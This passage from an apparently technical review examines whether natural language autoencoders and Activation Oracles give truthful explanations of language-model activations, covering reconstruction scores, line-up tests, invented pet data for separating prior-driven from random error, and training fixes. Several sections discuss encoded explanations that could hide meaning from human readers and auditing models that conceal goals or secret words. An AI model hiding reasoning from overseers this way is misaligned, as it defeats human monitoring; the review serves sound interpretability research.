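It is less clear how common codes are in NLAs for real language models. When Dingeto trained an NLA on the small pretrained model Pythia-160M, 48% of the words it stated were grounded and only 6% were true, which is consistent with a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing explanations and found little evidence of them. But paraphrasing mainly tests for codes that depend on exact wording. If "market" stood for "forest", a paraphrase that said "bazaar" might allow equally accurate reconstruction.

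### The same score with the meanings swapped

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Suppose an NLA correctly puts Mia in the forest. We could change the verbalizer to swap the words "forest" and "market" in everything it writes, and change the reconstructor to swap them back before it reads the text. Every rebuilt activation would stay the same, but a person reading the explanation would think that Mia was at the market.

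The argument works for any reversible rewriting $\sigma$ of the explanations. If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V,$$

so any score that depends only on the round trip is unchanged. Whether a person can understand the explanations does change, because it depends on the words meaning what that person takes them to mean.

This result shows that a wholesale swap is possible, but one is unlikely in practice because NLAs start from descriptions in ordinary English, and the penalty for moving away from that warm start does depend on the choice of words. Denamganaï also accepts that reconstruction and readability may go together in the NLAs that training produces. Still, the NLA that Zhang and Turner started from false descriptions reconstructed almost as well as a normal one, so a good score doesn't guarantee true claims even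 when no swap has occurred.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï then measured directly how much an explanation helps a reader tell true claims from false ones. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations and the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "reality-shifting" with time travel. Another language model read the NLA's explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

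The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. But the wording of a line-up can give the answer away, for example if all the rivals share an odd phrase. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

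$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

In an easier version of the test, the wrong accounts were true accounts of other conversations. The table shows the score for this version first, then the results against wrong accounts that were close to the correct one.

| What the reader used | Score against other conversations | Score against close rivals | Floor | Gain | Gain with true account paraphrased |
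|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by a language model | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA explanation, read by a language model | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA explanation, compared by its own reconstructor | 0.786 | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanation usually identified the right conversation but did little to distinguish a true account from a similar false one. With Gemma-3-12B, a language model reading the explanations gained about 25%, which is better but still far less than the transcript provides. The reconstructor's gain nearly disappeared when the true account was paraphrased, so the reconstructor was probably responding more to wording than to facts.

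Private codes between a model's explainer and its reconstructor don't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did, but this advantage disappeared once the true accounts were paraphrased. The probe's low scores suggest that much of the detail is missing from the activation or hard to extract from it.

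Some features of the test make the gap between transcript and explanation look larger. Denamganaï kept only rivals that a language model had already rejected after reading the transcript, which partly accounts for the transcript's near-perfect score. Each explanation also came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, while auditors usually read explanations at many tokens. And an entirely true explanation can have a low gain, because it can't help the reader if it never mentions the claim that was changed.

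Other ways of turning activations into text did no better. An Activation Oracle gave a gain of 19% on Gemma, and the logit lens gave at most 7% on either model. The oracle received only the general request "Describe this text." at a layer it hadn't been trained on, so it might do better if asked about the specific claims.

### A hint that the explanations never mention

A reader with the transcript can answer questions about it without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested a fact about the target model's processing, namely whether a hint had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question.

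In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered B when the prompt contained no hint. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured D, the model switched to D, so the hint had caused the answer. When the professor favoured B instead, the model answered B, as it had without a hint. Both of these transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it recommends, so the run without a hint is needed to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

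Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to a right one. A reader who knew the right answers could therefore guess which hints had changed an answer. To account for this, Denamganaï also scored subsets in which every hint was wrong.

For Qwen, a linear probe at the position where the model was about to answer distinguished the two kinds of prompt with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions. For Gemma, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.76. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. The explanations gave readers gains of at most 8%, and the logit lens and the Activation Oracle gave gains of at most 5%.

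This is good evidence that NLA explanations can leave out information that is in the activation and matters to an auditor. The explanations instead contained what one would expect at that point in almost any multiple-choice question, which is consistent with a pull toward the prior. But they may have omitted the hint because it accounts for so little of the activation that mentioning it would barely improve the reconstruction.

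The comparison also favours the probe. Denamganaï trained it on labelled examples of this distinction and chose the position where it worked best on Qwen, whereas nobody directed the NLA or the oracle to that distinction. The probe might also be detecting only that the hint disagreed with the model's preferred answer, rather than that the hint caused the answer. An explanation at an earlier token might have mentioned the hint.

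### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld give a more general reason for results like these. They argue that reconstruction requires a text to identify an activation, not to say what the activation does. In their example, an explanation claims that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that its purpose is to let the model break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right region of activation space. If so, one could delete the second claim, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the edit happened to move the reconstructed vector.

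Finding out what an internal state does requires changing it and observing how the model's output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This supports describing the internal state as a step from Dallas to Austin. The description "the Lone Star State" also refers to Texas but leaves out that step. If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each description, both would receive the same score.

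Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a method similar to NLAs. Denamganaï reports that in an early experiment, its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. Chalnev concluded that the high retrieval rate was mostly evidence that the round trip worked, and little evidence of the descriptions' quality.

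Deleting true claims from NLA explanations hurts reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, which could suggest that the reconstruction score tracks truth. Šekrst and Geld answer that the score may only be tracking closeness to the text, which would also explain why deleting unrelated false claims hurt it least. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

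They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. Steering the model and rewriting its prompts changed how often the explanations mentioned tests, which shows that some internal state responds to the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that responded only to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the state exists than that the model believes it is being tested.

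### Using explanations as leads

The explanations can still be useful. Denamganaï quotes WorkspaceBench, an evaluation by Camila Blank and colleagues (2026) that tested whether NLAs and other tools reveal intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, a model that completes "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" with "Fe" presumably represents "iron" along the way. The NLAs revealed much of this content, but "nearly every NLA readout" contained a claim that the surrounding text directly contradicted. Blank and colleagues conclude that claims nobody can check deserve little trust.

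That conclusion is reasonable if most of the checkable claims are false, but a count of explanations with at least one error doesn't show that they are. If each explanation made ten independent claims, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, about 97% of explanations would contain an error ($1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$), even though most of the claims would be true. Denamganaï adds that an explanation with false claims can still help a reader if its true claims distinguish the right account from the wrong ones. The NLAs' success at finding steps like "iron" is also less impressive because a language model that saw only the prompt did well too.

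Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a high reconstruction score as proof that an explanation is true. They recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and testing them as hypotheses by other means. In one case, Claude ignored a rigged result from a tool and repeated its earlier answer. The explanations suggested that the model was relying on a cached answer. The researchers then used a method that doesn't depend on the NLA to trace which features had influenced the output, and the trace also pointed to a cached answer.

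This approach works because the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter once someone has tested it. Even if only one lead in ten is right, an NLA can save work when each lead is easy to test and the alternative is to search with no leads. How much work it saves depends on how well one could guess without it. For the Russian replies, Claude usually guessed the cause from a short description of the problem, so the NLA may have saved little.

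Recurring themes are more reliable than single details, but taking more samples from one activation does little to remove false claims. When Dingeto drew five explanations at a time and had a language model choose the most truthful one, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Apparently, too few of the samples were truthful for selection to help much.

The harder problem is that independent tests are least available where auditors need them most. One can check a claim about a cached answer by tracing features, but outside deliberately altered models, nobody knows in advance whether a model has a concealed goal. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose three rules:

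- Test a sample of the claims about what a state does by changing the state and observing the model's behaviour.
- Report those claims separately from the ones that only identify the activation, and mark them as hypotheses until they pass such a test.
- Publish the error rate for checkable claims, and assume that the uncheckable ones are at least as unreliable, with stricter standards when a mistake would be costly.

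The assumption in the last rule is a sensible precaution rather than a measured result, and Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the two error rates may differ. For the first rule, they suggest editing a claim, running both versions through the reconstructor and steering the model with the difference between the two outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to turn "rabbit" into "mouse", but Šekrst and Geld's own objection that the added vector may act like a new instruction applies to it.

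## Tests that separate prior-driven error from random error

A single wrong explanation could be a random error or the explainer's default answer. Telling these apart requires many inputs with known answers. The procedure below has six steps, and an invented data set about pets illustrates the first five.

In this data set, an explainer reads one activation from each of 1,000 short stories about a pet and names the animal.

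| True animal | Stories | Answer "dog" | Answer "cat" | Answer "ferret" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 525 | 520 | 4 | 1 | 1% |
| Cat | 375 | 60 | 312 | 3 | 17% |
| Ferret | 100 | 40 | 8 | 52 | 48% |

The explainer is wrong about 116 stories and answers "dog" for 100 of them. That looks like a default answer, but the activations might also encode ferret stories more weakly.

### Step 1: Measure the prior

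One test is to run the explainer on activations that hold no information about the answer, with the usual prompt and sampling settings, and record how often it gives each answer. The tester can insert the average activation or insert nothing. A vector of zeros won't work for Activation Oracles, because the formula that Karvonen and colleagues use divides each activation by its length, which would be zero. The explainer probably never received such inputs in training, so they may produce odd answers that real activations would not.

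A third option is to shuffle each entry of the real activations separately across the stories. This removes the information by breaking the pattern across entries, while each entry keeps a realistic value. Swapping whole activations between stories would only reorder the explainer's 1,000 answers. They would still be 62% "dog", 32% "cat" and 6% "ferret", which mixes the prior with correct readings. Denamganaï used such swaps to set a floor for scoring, and they suit that purpose better than measuring a prior.

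Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, used shuffled brain scans to test a method that reconstructs the picture a person is looking at. They generated five images from each shuffled scan and kept the one most similar to the real picture, as the method's developers had done with unshuffled scans. The results still looked convincing, although the shuffled scans held no information about the pictures.

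If researchers normally pick the best of several outputs, they should do the same when they measure the prior, because more attempts give more chances for an accidental match. Patchscopes, for example, gets 32 attempts at each question. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates the effect with a 2% chance that an output looks right when the target is absent, which grows to 33% over 20 independent attempts.

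Suppose shuffling the entries yields "dog" 80% of the time, "cat" 16% and "ferret" 4%, and the other two options agree to within a few points. If the three options disagreed, it would make sense to repeat the later steps with each version of the prior.

These figures show the explainer's default for an empty input, not what it tends to output once it has recognised part of a story. A park and a lead, for example, would presumably make "dog" even more likely. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on reconstructing imagined pictures from brain activity, proposes a measure of how much an output depends on the brain signal. The measure includes a comparison within the same category. In the pet example, one could swap the activations of two dog stories and check whether the rest of the description changes. The review describes the measure as a diagnostic that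 still needs validation on independent data.

### Step 2: Plot error against typicality

An input's typicality is the natural log of the probability that the measured prior gives its true answer. It is −0.22 for a dog story, −1.83 for a cat story and −3.22 for a ferret story. The error rates are 1%, 17% and 48% respectively, so errors are much more frequent when typicality is lower.

To measure a free-text explainer's prior for the true statement, researchers can insert an uninformative activation, force the explainer to write the statement, and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer statements get lower totals whatever their content, so the comparison should use statements of the same form, such as "The patient's name is Mr. Smith" and "The patient's name is Ms. Montgomery". Rare names also tend to have more tokens, which gives the explainer more chances to make a mistake. Comparing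 names with equal numbers of tokens would remove that difference.

The plot must use error rates, because by count the cat stories produce more errors than the ferret stories (63 against 48).

A steep curve doesn't show that the explainer relies too heavily on its prior. A correct posterior sampler also makes more errors on rare types, and ferrets may be harder to read from the activations.

### Step 3: Fit the answers to the truth and the prior

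The content of the wrong answers is more informative than their number. Wrong answers about cat stories split 60 to 3 between "dog" and "ferret". This 20 to 1 ratio matches the measured prior, which is 80% for "dog" and 4% for "ferret". Random errors would have split about evenly between the two.

A simple model describes the whole table. When the true animal is $i$, the probability of answering $j$ is

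$$P(j\mid i)\propto p_j^{\,b}\,R^{[i=j]},$$

where $p_j$ is the prior probability from step 1, and the factor $R$ applies only to the true answer. With $b=0$, wrong answers fall evenly on the other labels, and with $b=1$ they follow the prior. $R$ measures how strongly the activation favours the truth. The invented table fits $b=1$ and $R=26$ exactly. For a ferret story, the weights are 80 for "dog", 16 for "cat" and $4\times26=104$ for "ferret", which gives probabilities of 40%, 8% and 52%. With real data, one would estimate $b$ and $R$ by maximum likelihood and resample the stories to see how uncertain $b$ is.

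For numerical outputs, one can regress the explainer's estimate on the true value and the explainer's default estimate for that input. The default must vary between inputs, for example because the questions differ, or the regression can't separate its effect from the intercept.

A quicker check is to compare opposite cells of the table. The explainer mistakes 40 ferrets for dogs and one dog for a ferret, whereas correct posterior sampling would make those counts equal. However, dogs are the subject of 52.5% of the test stories but 80% of the default answers, and this mismatch can make the counts unequal even for a correct sampler.

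Missing information can produce the same table, but the explainer's answer probabilities can help detect it. Suppose the prior odds of "ferret" against "dog" are 1 to 20, and for a ferret story the explainer gives "dog" a probability of 60% and "ferret" 30%. The odds have risen to 1 to 2, so the activation supplied evidence for "ferret", but not enough to overcome the prior. If the odds had stayed at 1 to 20, the explainer would have extracted nothing that distinguishes the two animals, and another method, such as a probe, would be needed to find out whether the activation contained that information.

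*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that Activation Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was 50% accurate, no better than chance. But ranking the cases by the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The scores therefore contained information about the correct answer, so missing information can't explain the 50% accuracy.

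### Step 4: Make the truth and the prior conflict

The ferret stories in the first table may differ from the dog stories in many ways besides the animal. To control for this, the test can use matched pairs of stories that differ only in the animal, placed in two settings. In the first setting, a walk in the park, readers would expect a dog. In the second, a rabbit hunt, a ferret is about as likely as a dog. A language model can check these expectations by filling in the animal's name where it has been left blank. Each cell of the invented results covers 100 stories.

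| Setting | Dogs called "ferret" | Ferrets called "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit hunt | 10 | 10 |
| Walk in the park | 1 | 50 |

In the rabbit hunt, the explainer identifies ferrets as accurately as dogs, so ferrets aren't just harder to read. Moving to the park makes it more accurate on dogs but less accurate on ferrets, and raises the odds of "dog" about tenfold for both animals. General confusion about park stories would increase errors on both. Li and colleagues' shuffled personas create the same kind of conflict between a name and the facts about a person.

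With free-text explanations, each story can serve as the control for its partner, as in the pairs of similar texts that Lek and colleagues used. They scored each explanation by

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{hard}})}.$$

Here $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability that a language model gives the right answer $y$ after reading the explanation $z$. $z_{\text{matched}}$ describes the text in question, and $z_{\text{hard}}$ describes its partner. Explanations that mention only "a pet in the park" would score zero because they are equally helpful for the dog and the ferret.

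The conflict could still arise in the target model rather than the explainer. If the target represents the ferret on a lead as something like a dog, "dog" is a fair reading of its activation. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of dogs and ferrets in both settings would help locate the problem. If the probe found the ferret in 88% of the park stories, the explainer would be losing information that the activations contain. If the probe failed too, the test would not show which model caused the conflict.

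### Step 5: Resample and retrain

Researchers can train several explainers from different random seeds and draw several answers from each explainer for every activation. They score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average squared score then splits into parts that they can estimate from pairs of answers about the same story.

Suppose the explainers are wrong in 48% of their answers about the 100 ferret stories. Two answers from the same explainer are both wrong 44% of the time, and two from separately trained explainers are both wrong 36% of the time.

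| Part of the error | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Remains after averaging over explainers and samples | 36 | 36 |
| Particular to one trained explainer | 44 − 36 | 8 |
| Sampling noise | 48 − 44 | 4 |

Averaging more samples from one explainer would therefore remove only 4 of the 48 percentage points of error. If the explainers' errors were independent, two explainers would both be wrong 23% of the time ($0.48^2$). They are both wrong 36% of the time, so they tend to fail on the same stories.

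The part that remains includes errors on any story whose activation lacks information about the animal, so it doesn't directly measure the prior. Explainers trained on the same descriptions will also share most of their defaults. Training some of them on descriptions by a different writer would show how much of the shared error depends on who wrote the descriptions.

For the same reason, a claim that recurs across samples may be true, or it may recur only because the prior makes it likely. Bauer and colleagues report a case where recurring answers were usually right. An oracle had to name a model's secret word, and 46.6% of its answers were correct. On the 19.4% of items where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% were correct.

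*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how a correct reading can be weak evidence that the verbalizer detected the hidden word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used released natural language autoencoders on models that had each learned to hide one of 20 words. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The word "book" came up often for the model that was hiding it, but with Qwen2.5-7B it also appeared in 40% of the readings of models hiding other words. A reading counted if any of its four samples contained the word.

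Kamitani and Shirakawa would express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio. "Book" appears in 40% of the other models' readings, so even if it appeared in every reading of the model that hides it, the ratio would be only $1/0.40=2.5$. For a word that appears in 2% of the other models' readings, the ratio could reach 50. Counting repetitions without this comparison overstates the evidence for words that the explainer uses often.

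Repetitions may also come from the same evidence. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 user prompts, but the text before the user's prompt was always the same, so the activations at those early positions were identical too. Agreement across the 20 prompts at those positions is agreement among repeated samples from one activation. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about successes that share a model or a shortcut, where the evidence levels off as the number of successes grows.

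### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether agreement between samples can tell an auditor how far to trust an answer. Each of four oracles read 20 altered models that hid different words. With 100 prompts for the altered models and three questions for the oracle, this gave 6,000 samples per oracle for each method. The oracle received no text from the altered models, so without activations it could have been right at most 5% of the time.

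Torrielli and colleagues compared five main methods of measuring the oracle's confidence. In the first, the oracle output its confidence as a number. In the second, they scored five verbal labels ranging from "very low" to "very high". The third used the probability of the answer word, and the fourth used the share of 20 sampled answers that gave the most common word. The fifth scored each of the 20 possible words directly.

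Calibration was measured by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. For the most common answer at temperature 1, the average gap was 5.7 percentage points on Qwen3-8B but between 13 and 18 points on the other three oracles. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. On Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut the gap from 17.7 to 5.4 points, while accuracy barely changed. Asking for confidence as a number was useless, and Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time.

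Scoring the 20 words directly gave the highest accuracy. On Qwen3-8B it was right 65% of the time, compared with about 40% for the most common sampled answer. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". On those samples, direct scoring still found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, depending on the oracle. This is good evidence that the oracle had extracted information that its default answers left out. However, an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list of candidates to score.

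Good average calibration can hide failures on unusual inputs, because the calculation groups answers by confidence and not by type of input. Suppose an explainer reports 80% confidence on 900 typical inputs and 100 unusual ones, and is right about 783 of the typical inputs and 17 of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the calibration gap is zero. But its confidence is 63 points too high on the unusual inputs. Using agreement between samples to measure confidence may make this worse. If an explainer gives the same default answer whenever it fails to recognise something unusual, its samples will agree most where they are wrong.

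Accuracy varied greatly between secret words. On Qwen3-8B, the most common answer was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock", and on Gemma-2-9B it was never right for "wave" or "song". Torrielli and colleagues also fitted four adjustments to the confidence scores using ten of the words and tested the adjustments on the other ten. On Qwen3-8B, three of the four increased the gap from about 6 points to about 9. When they split the samples at random, so that the same words appeared in both halves, all four reduced it to about 3 points or less. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the adjustments carried over well to new words and cut the gap from 15 points to less than 2.

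These differences between words may have little to do with typicality. Accuracy for "rock" was 59% on Gemma-3-27B, so the word isn't hard for every oracle. The altered models may also differ in how strongly they encode their secret words. Nobody appears to have published a plot of explainer error against the typicality of the true answer, and accuracy by secret word is about the closest substitute. Torrielli and colleagues' setup would suit such a plot well, because one could score the 20 words with no activation inserted and compare those scores with the accuracy for each word.

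### Step 6: Change the prior

The most direct test is to retrain the explainer with a different prior while keeping the target model and test inputs the same. If the pet explainer were retrained on mostly ferrets, its wrong answers should shift from "dog" to "ferret". Information missing from the activations can't account for such a shift, because the activations don't change. Altering the warm starts for natural language autoencoders was one such test, and the false details followed the training descriptions.

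Retraining can also make an explainer better or worse at reading activations, so the test needs a second retrained explainer for comparison. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* makes this comparison with oracles trained on activations from copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. For copies trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. The drop from 94% to 71% seems to be a general effect of the retraining, while the further drop to 35% is specific to the word. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the word.

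An extreme version is to leave a whole category out of the training data. Shirakawa and colleagues did this with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 brain scans per person. In the decoders they studied, a regression turns each scan into a list of numbers that represents a caption for the picture the person saw, and an image generator draws a picture from those numbers. When grouped by these caption numbers, the pictures in the dataset fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The training and test pictures came largely from the same groups.

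To test pictures of skiing, for example, Shirakawa and colleagues removed every skiing picture from the training data. For comparison, they also trained on the same number of pictures with skiing included. They checked whether each prediction was closest to the average of its own group, which would happen 1 time in 40 by guessing. When a group was removed from training, accuracy for that group was often 0%, and the predictions fell into other groups. Random errors would occasionally have landed in the right group, so accuracy this low suggests that the decoder's predictions were drawn from the categories it had learned.

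The mathematics of the regression explains why. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs,

$$\hat y=\sum_i m_i\,y_i,$$

where each $y_i$ represents one training picture and the weights $m_i$ depend on the new scan. If no combination of the training pictures points toward skiing, the prediction can't either, however clearly the scan reflects it.

Missing information probably doesn't explain all of these decoders' failures. In another dataset, people looked at simple geometric shapes, but the decoders produced realistic pictures that looked little like them. An older method that uses different image features reconstructed the shapes faithfully from the same dataset. Those scans therefore contained enough information to reconstruct the shapes, though the other scans may not have contained enough to identify skiing.

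A common measure of success largely failed to detect the failure. The score is how often a prediction is closer to the true picture than to another picture chosen at random from the test set. Even with the group removed, it was often above the 50% expected from guessing. A skiing picture decoded as surfing would pass this test easily if the other picture showed a giraffe. Denamganaï's results for text explanations follow the same pattern.

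Leaving out a category is harder with an explainer built from a language model. Researchers can delete every mention of skiing from its training descriptions, but the model also learned about skiing in pretraining. Testing with invented people and places avoids this problem, though an explainer may then fail because it has never written their names.

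## Training methods meant to reduce invented detail

A training method can reduce invented details by weakening the explainer's prior, by giving the explainer more information about the activation, or by training it to omit details it can't recover from the activation. The difference matters to an auditor because more information can let the explainer report unusual content it used to miss, while training it only to omit details does not.

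### Questions that the activations can answer

Activation Oracles learn partly from LatentQA's questions about the details of long prompts. Bauer and colleagues argue that the activations often don't hold these details, so the training may reward guessing. They replaced these questions with ones about the target model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a reasoning trace in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from activations in the first part. Bauer and colleagues told Sonnet to write questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The method therefore relies on Sonnet to judge whether the activations hold the answer.

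Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests on which a score of 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. The full recipe reached 0.435. It also trains on the target model's own writing instead of web text, reads five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubles the strength of the inserted activation.

Reading more layers or more tokens gives a model more evidence. Reading more tokens reduced hallucination roughly in proportion to the number of activations. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA activations from 28 layers and a pooled summary of earlier tokens. The summary helped it identify when a text was written, but neither addition clearly helped it identify the author's age or tell whether a hint had changed an answer.

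Doubling the inserted activation changes how much the oracle relies on that activation relative to its prior. Bauer and colleagues suggest that one token rarely determines a language model's whole explanation, and that a larger vector helps overcome this tendency. The change barely affected the overall score but raised the hallucination score, where higher is better, from 79% to 85%.

The new questions at first made hallucination worse, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to more specific answers that are easier to prove wrong. The hallucination score then improved from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes. This score averages four tests, including one on predicting a hidden number, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that contain invented details. The oracle seems to have become better informed and more likely to give definite answers, rather than better at declining to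 answer.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the activations. In an early run, a model trained on the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well, though Bauer and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence. They also tried to train the model directly not to hallucinate, by rewarding answers that a language model judged good. The results were unstable, largely because the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

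### Writing out the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* gives its judge the easier task of comparing an answer with the original text. Its method, AVPO, uses two models. An inverter receives one activation, without seeing a question, and writes the text that the activation seems to come from. A separate language model then answers questions using only what the inverter wrote. When an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the inverter's text was already missing the detail.

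The inverter first learns to reproduce short texts from their last activation. It then writes eight versions of each text. A language model answers one question about the gist and one about a detail from each version, and a judge scores the answers. The reward is

$$0.35\,G+0.35\,D+0.30\,A,$$

where $G$ and $D$ are the scores for gist and detail, and $A$ measures how well the names and numbers match the original. The best version $z^+$ and the worst version $z^-$ form a training pair if their rewards differ enough. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimises

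$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the inverter in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the round. The loss falls as the better version gains probability relative to the worse one. The contrast between the two seems essential. In a test on Qwen3-4B, one round of DPO raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.334, while further training on only the better versions raised it to 0.257.

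The table shows a Qwen3-4B inverter that reads activations from Llama-3.1-8B. A text counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences repeat earlier ones.

| Training | Overall score | Questions answered | Repetitive texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.389 | 96.5% | 1.5% | 29 words |
| One round of DPO | 0.472 | 95.0% | 10.8% | 41 words |
| Four rounds of DPO | 0.624 | 88.9% | 36.6% | 48 words |

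The best earlier decoder scored 0.492, so the improvement is large. However, the same language model answered and judged the questions in both training and testing, so the inverter may partly have learned to write what suits that model. Names and numbers also matched less well over the rounds.

The reward gives mixed incentives for guessing. Suppose the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the inverter can identify only "Alice" with confidence. The term $A$ is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both lists. Writing only "Alice" scores $2/4=0.5$. Adding a place scores $4/5=0.8$ if it is right and $2/5=0.4$ if it is wrong, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The other two terms reward guessing. The answering model's instructions forbid it to say that it can't tell, and a refusal scores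 zero, just like a wrong answer.

Four rounds of DPO raised the rate at which the method invents patients' names on the clinical summaries from 6% to 10%, so DPO doesn't explain why the rate is so low. A likelier reason is that the inverter is trained to reproduce text and is never given a question that calls for a name.

DPO also made some ordinary facts harder to recover. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, and accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%. With no information about the patient, the answering model scores 70% on sex and 20% on age.

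Two of the published examples show how DPO can help or harm an audit. For the question about the cure-all herb, the supervised inverter invented a supplement called "NeuroBoost". After DPO, it wrote about a "new health product", which is vaguer but not false. For the request for a podcast script on why women are inferior to men, the supervised inverter wrote about becoming a white supremacist, which is wrong but would alarm an auditor. After DPO, the answer was "a persuasive piece promoting a lifestyle", which is also wrong and would not alarm an auditor.

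### Rewarding explanations that rule out activations

In standard NLA training, the reconstructor must turn an explanation into a single vector. If the explanation fits several activations, the reconstructor's best output points toward their average. Lek and colleagues observe that an explanation can therefore rule out many possibilities without increasing the reward.

They illustrate this with an activation vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, so no direction is a better guess than any other. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2 for the four directions, which averages 2. If the explanation is "horizontal", the guess "right" has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. The explanation has halved the possibilities, but the expected reward is the same.

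Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor recover the original from the noisy vector and the explanation together. Suppose that the true direction is $(1,0)$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate, and the noisy vector is $y=(0.55,0.5)$. The probability of each direction $u$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-u\|^2}{2\times0.6^2}\right).$$

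Without an explanation, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" 44%, with the rest split between "left" and "down". The best estimate is the weighted average, about $(0.48,0.41)$, and its squared error is 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up" and "down" and raises "right" to 96%. The estimate becomes $(0.91,0)$, and its squared error falls to 0.008.

Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many noise levels. Most of the useful signal comes from the middle levels, because the vector itself reveals the answer when there is almost no noise, and only the average matters when there is almost nothing but noise. Over the whole range, "horizontal" scores about $\log 2$ higher than an uninformative explanation, which is the information gained by narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

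Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models and counted claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

| Target model | False or unsupported claims, standard NLA | Flow-NLA | Share of text in such claims, standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 44.2% | 33.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 41.5% | 38.9% |

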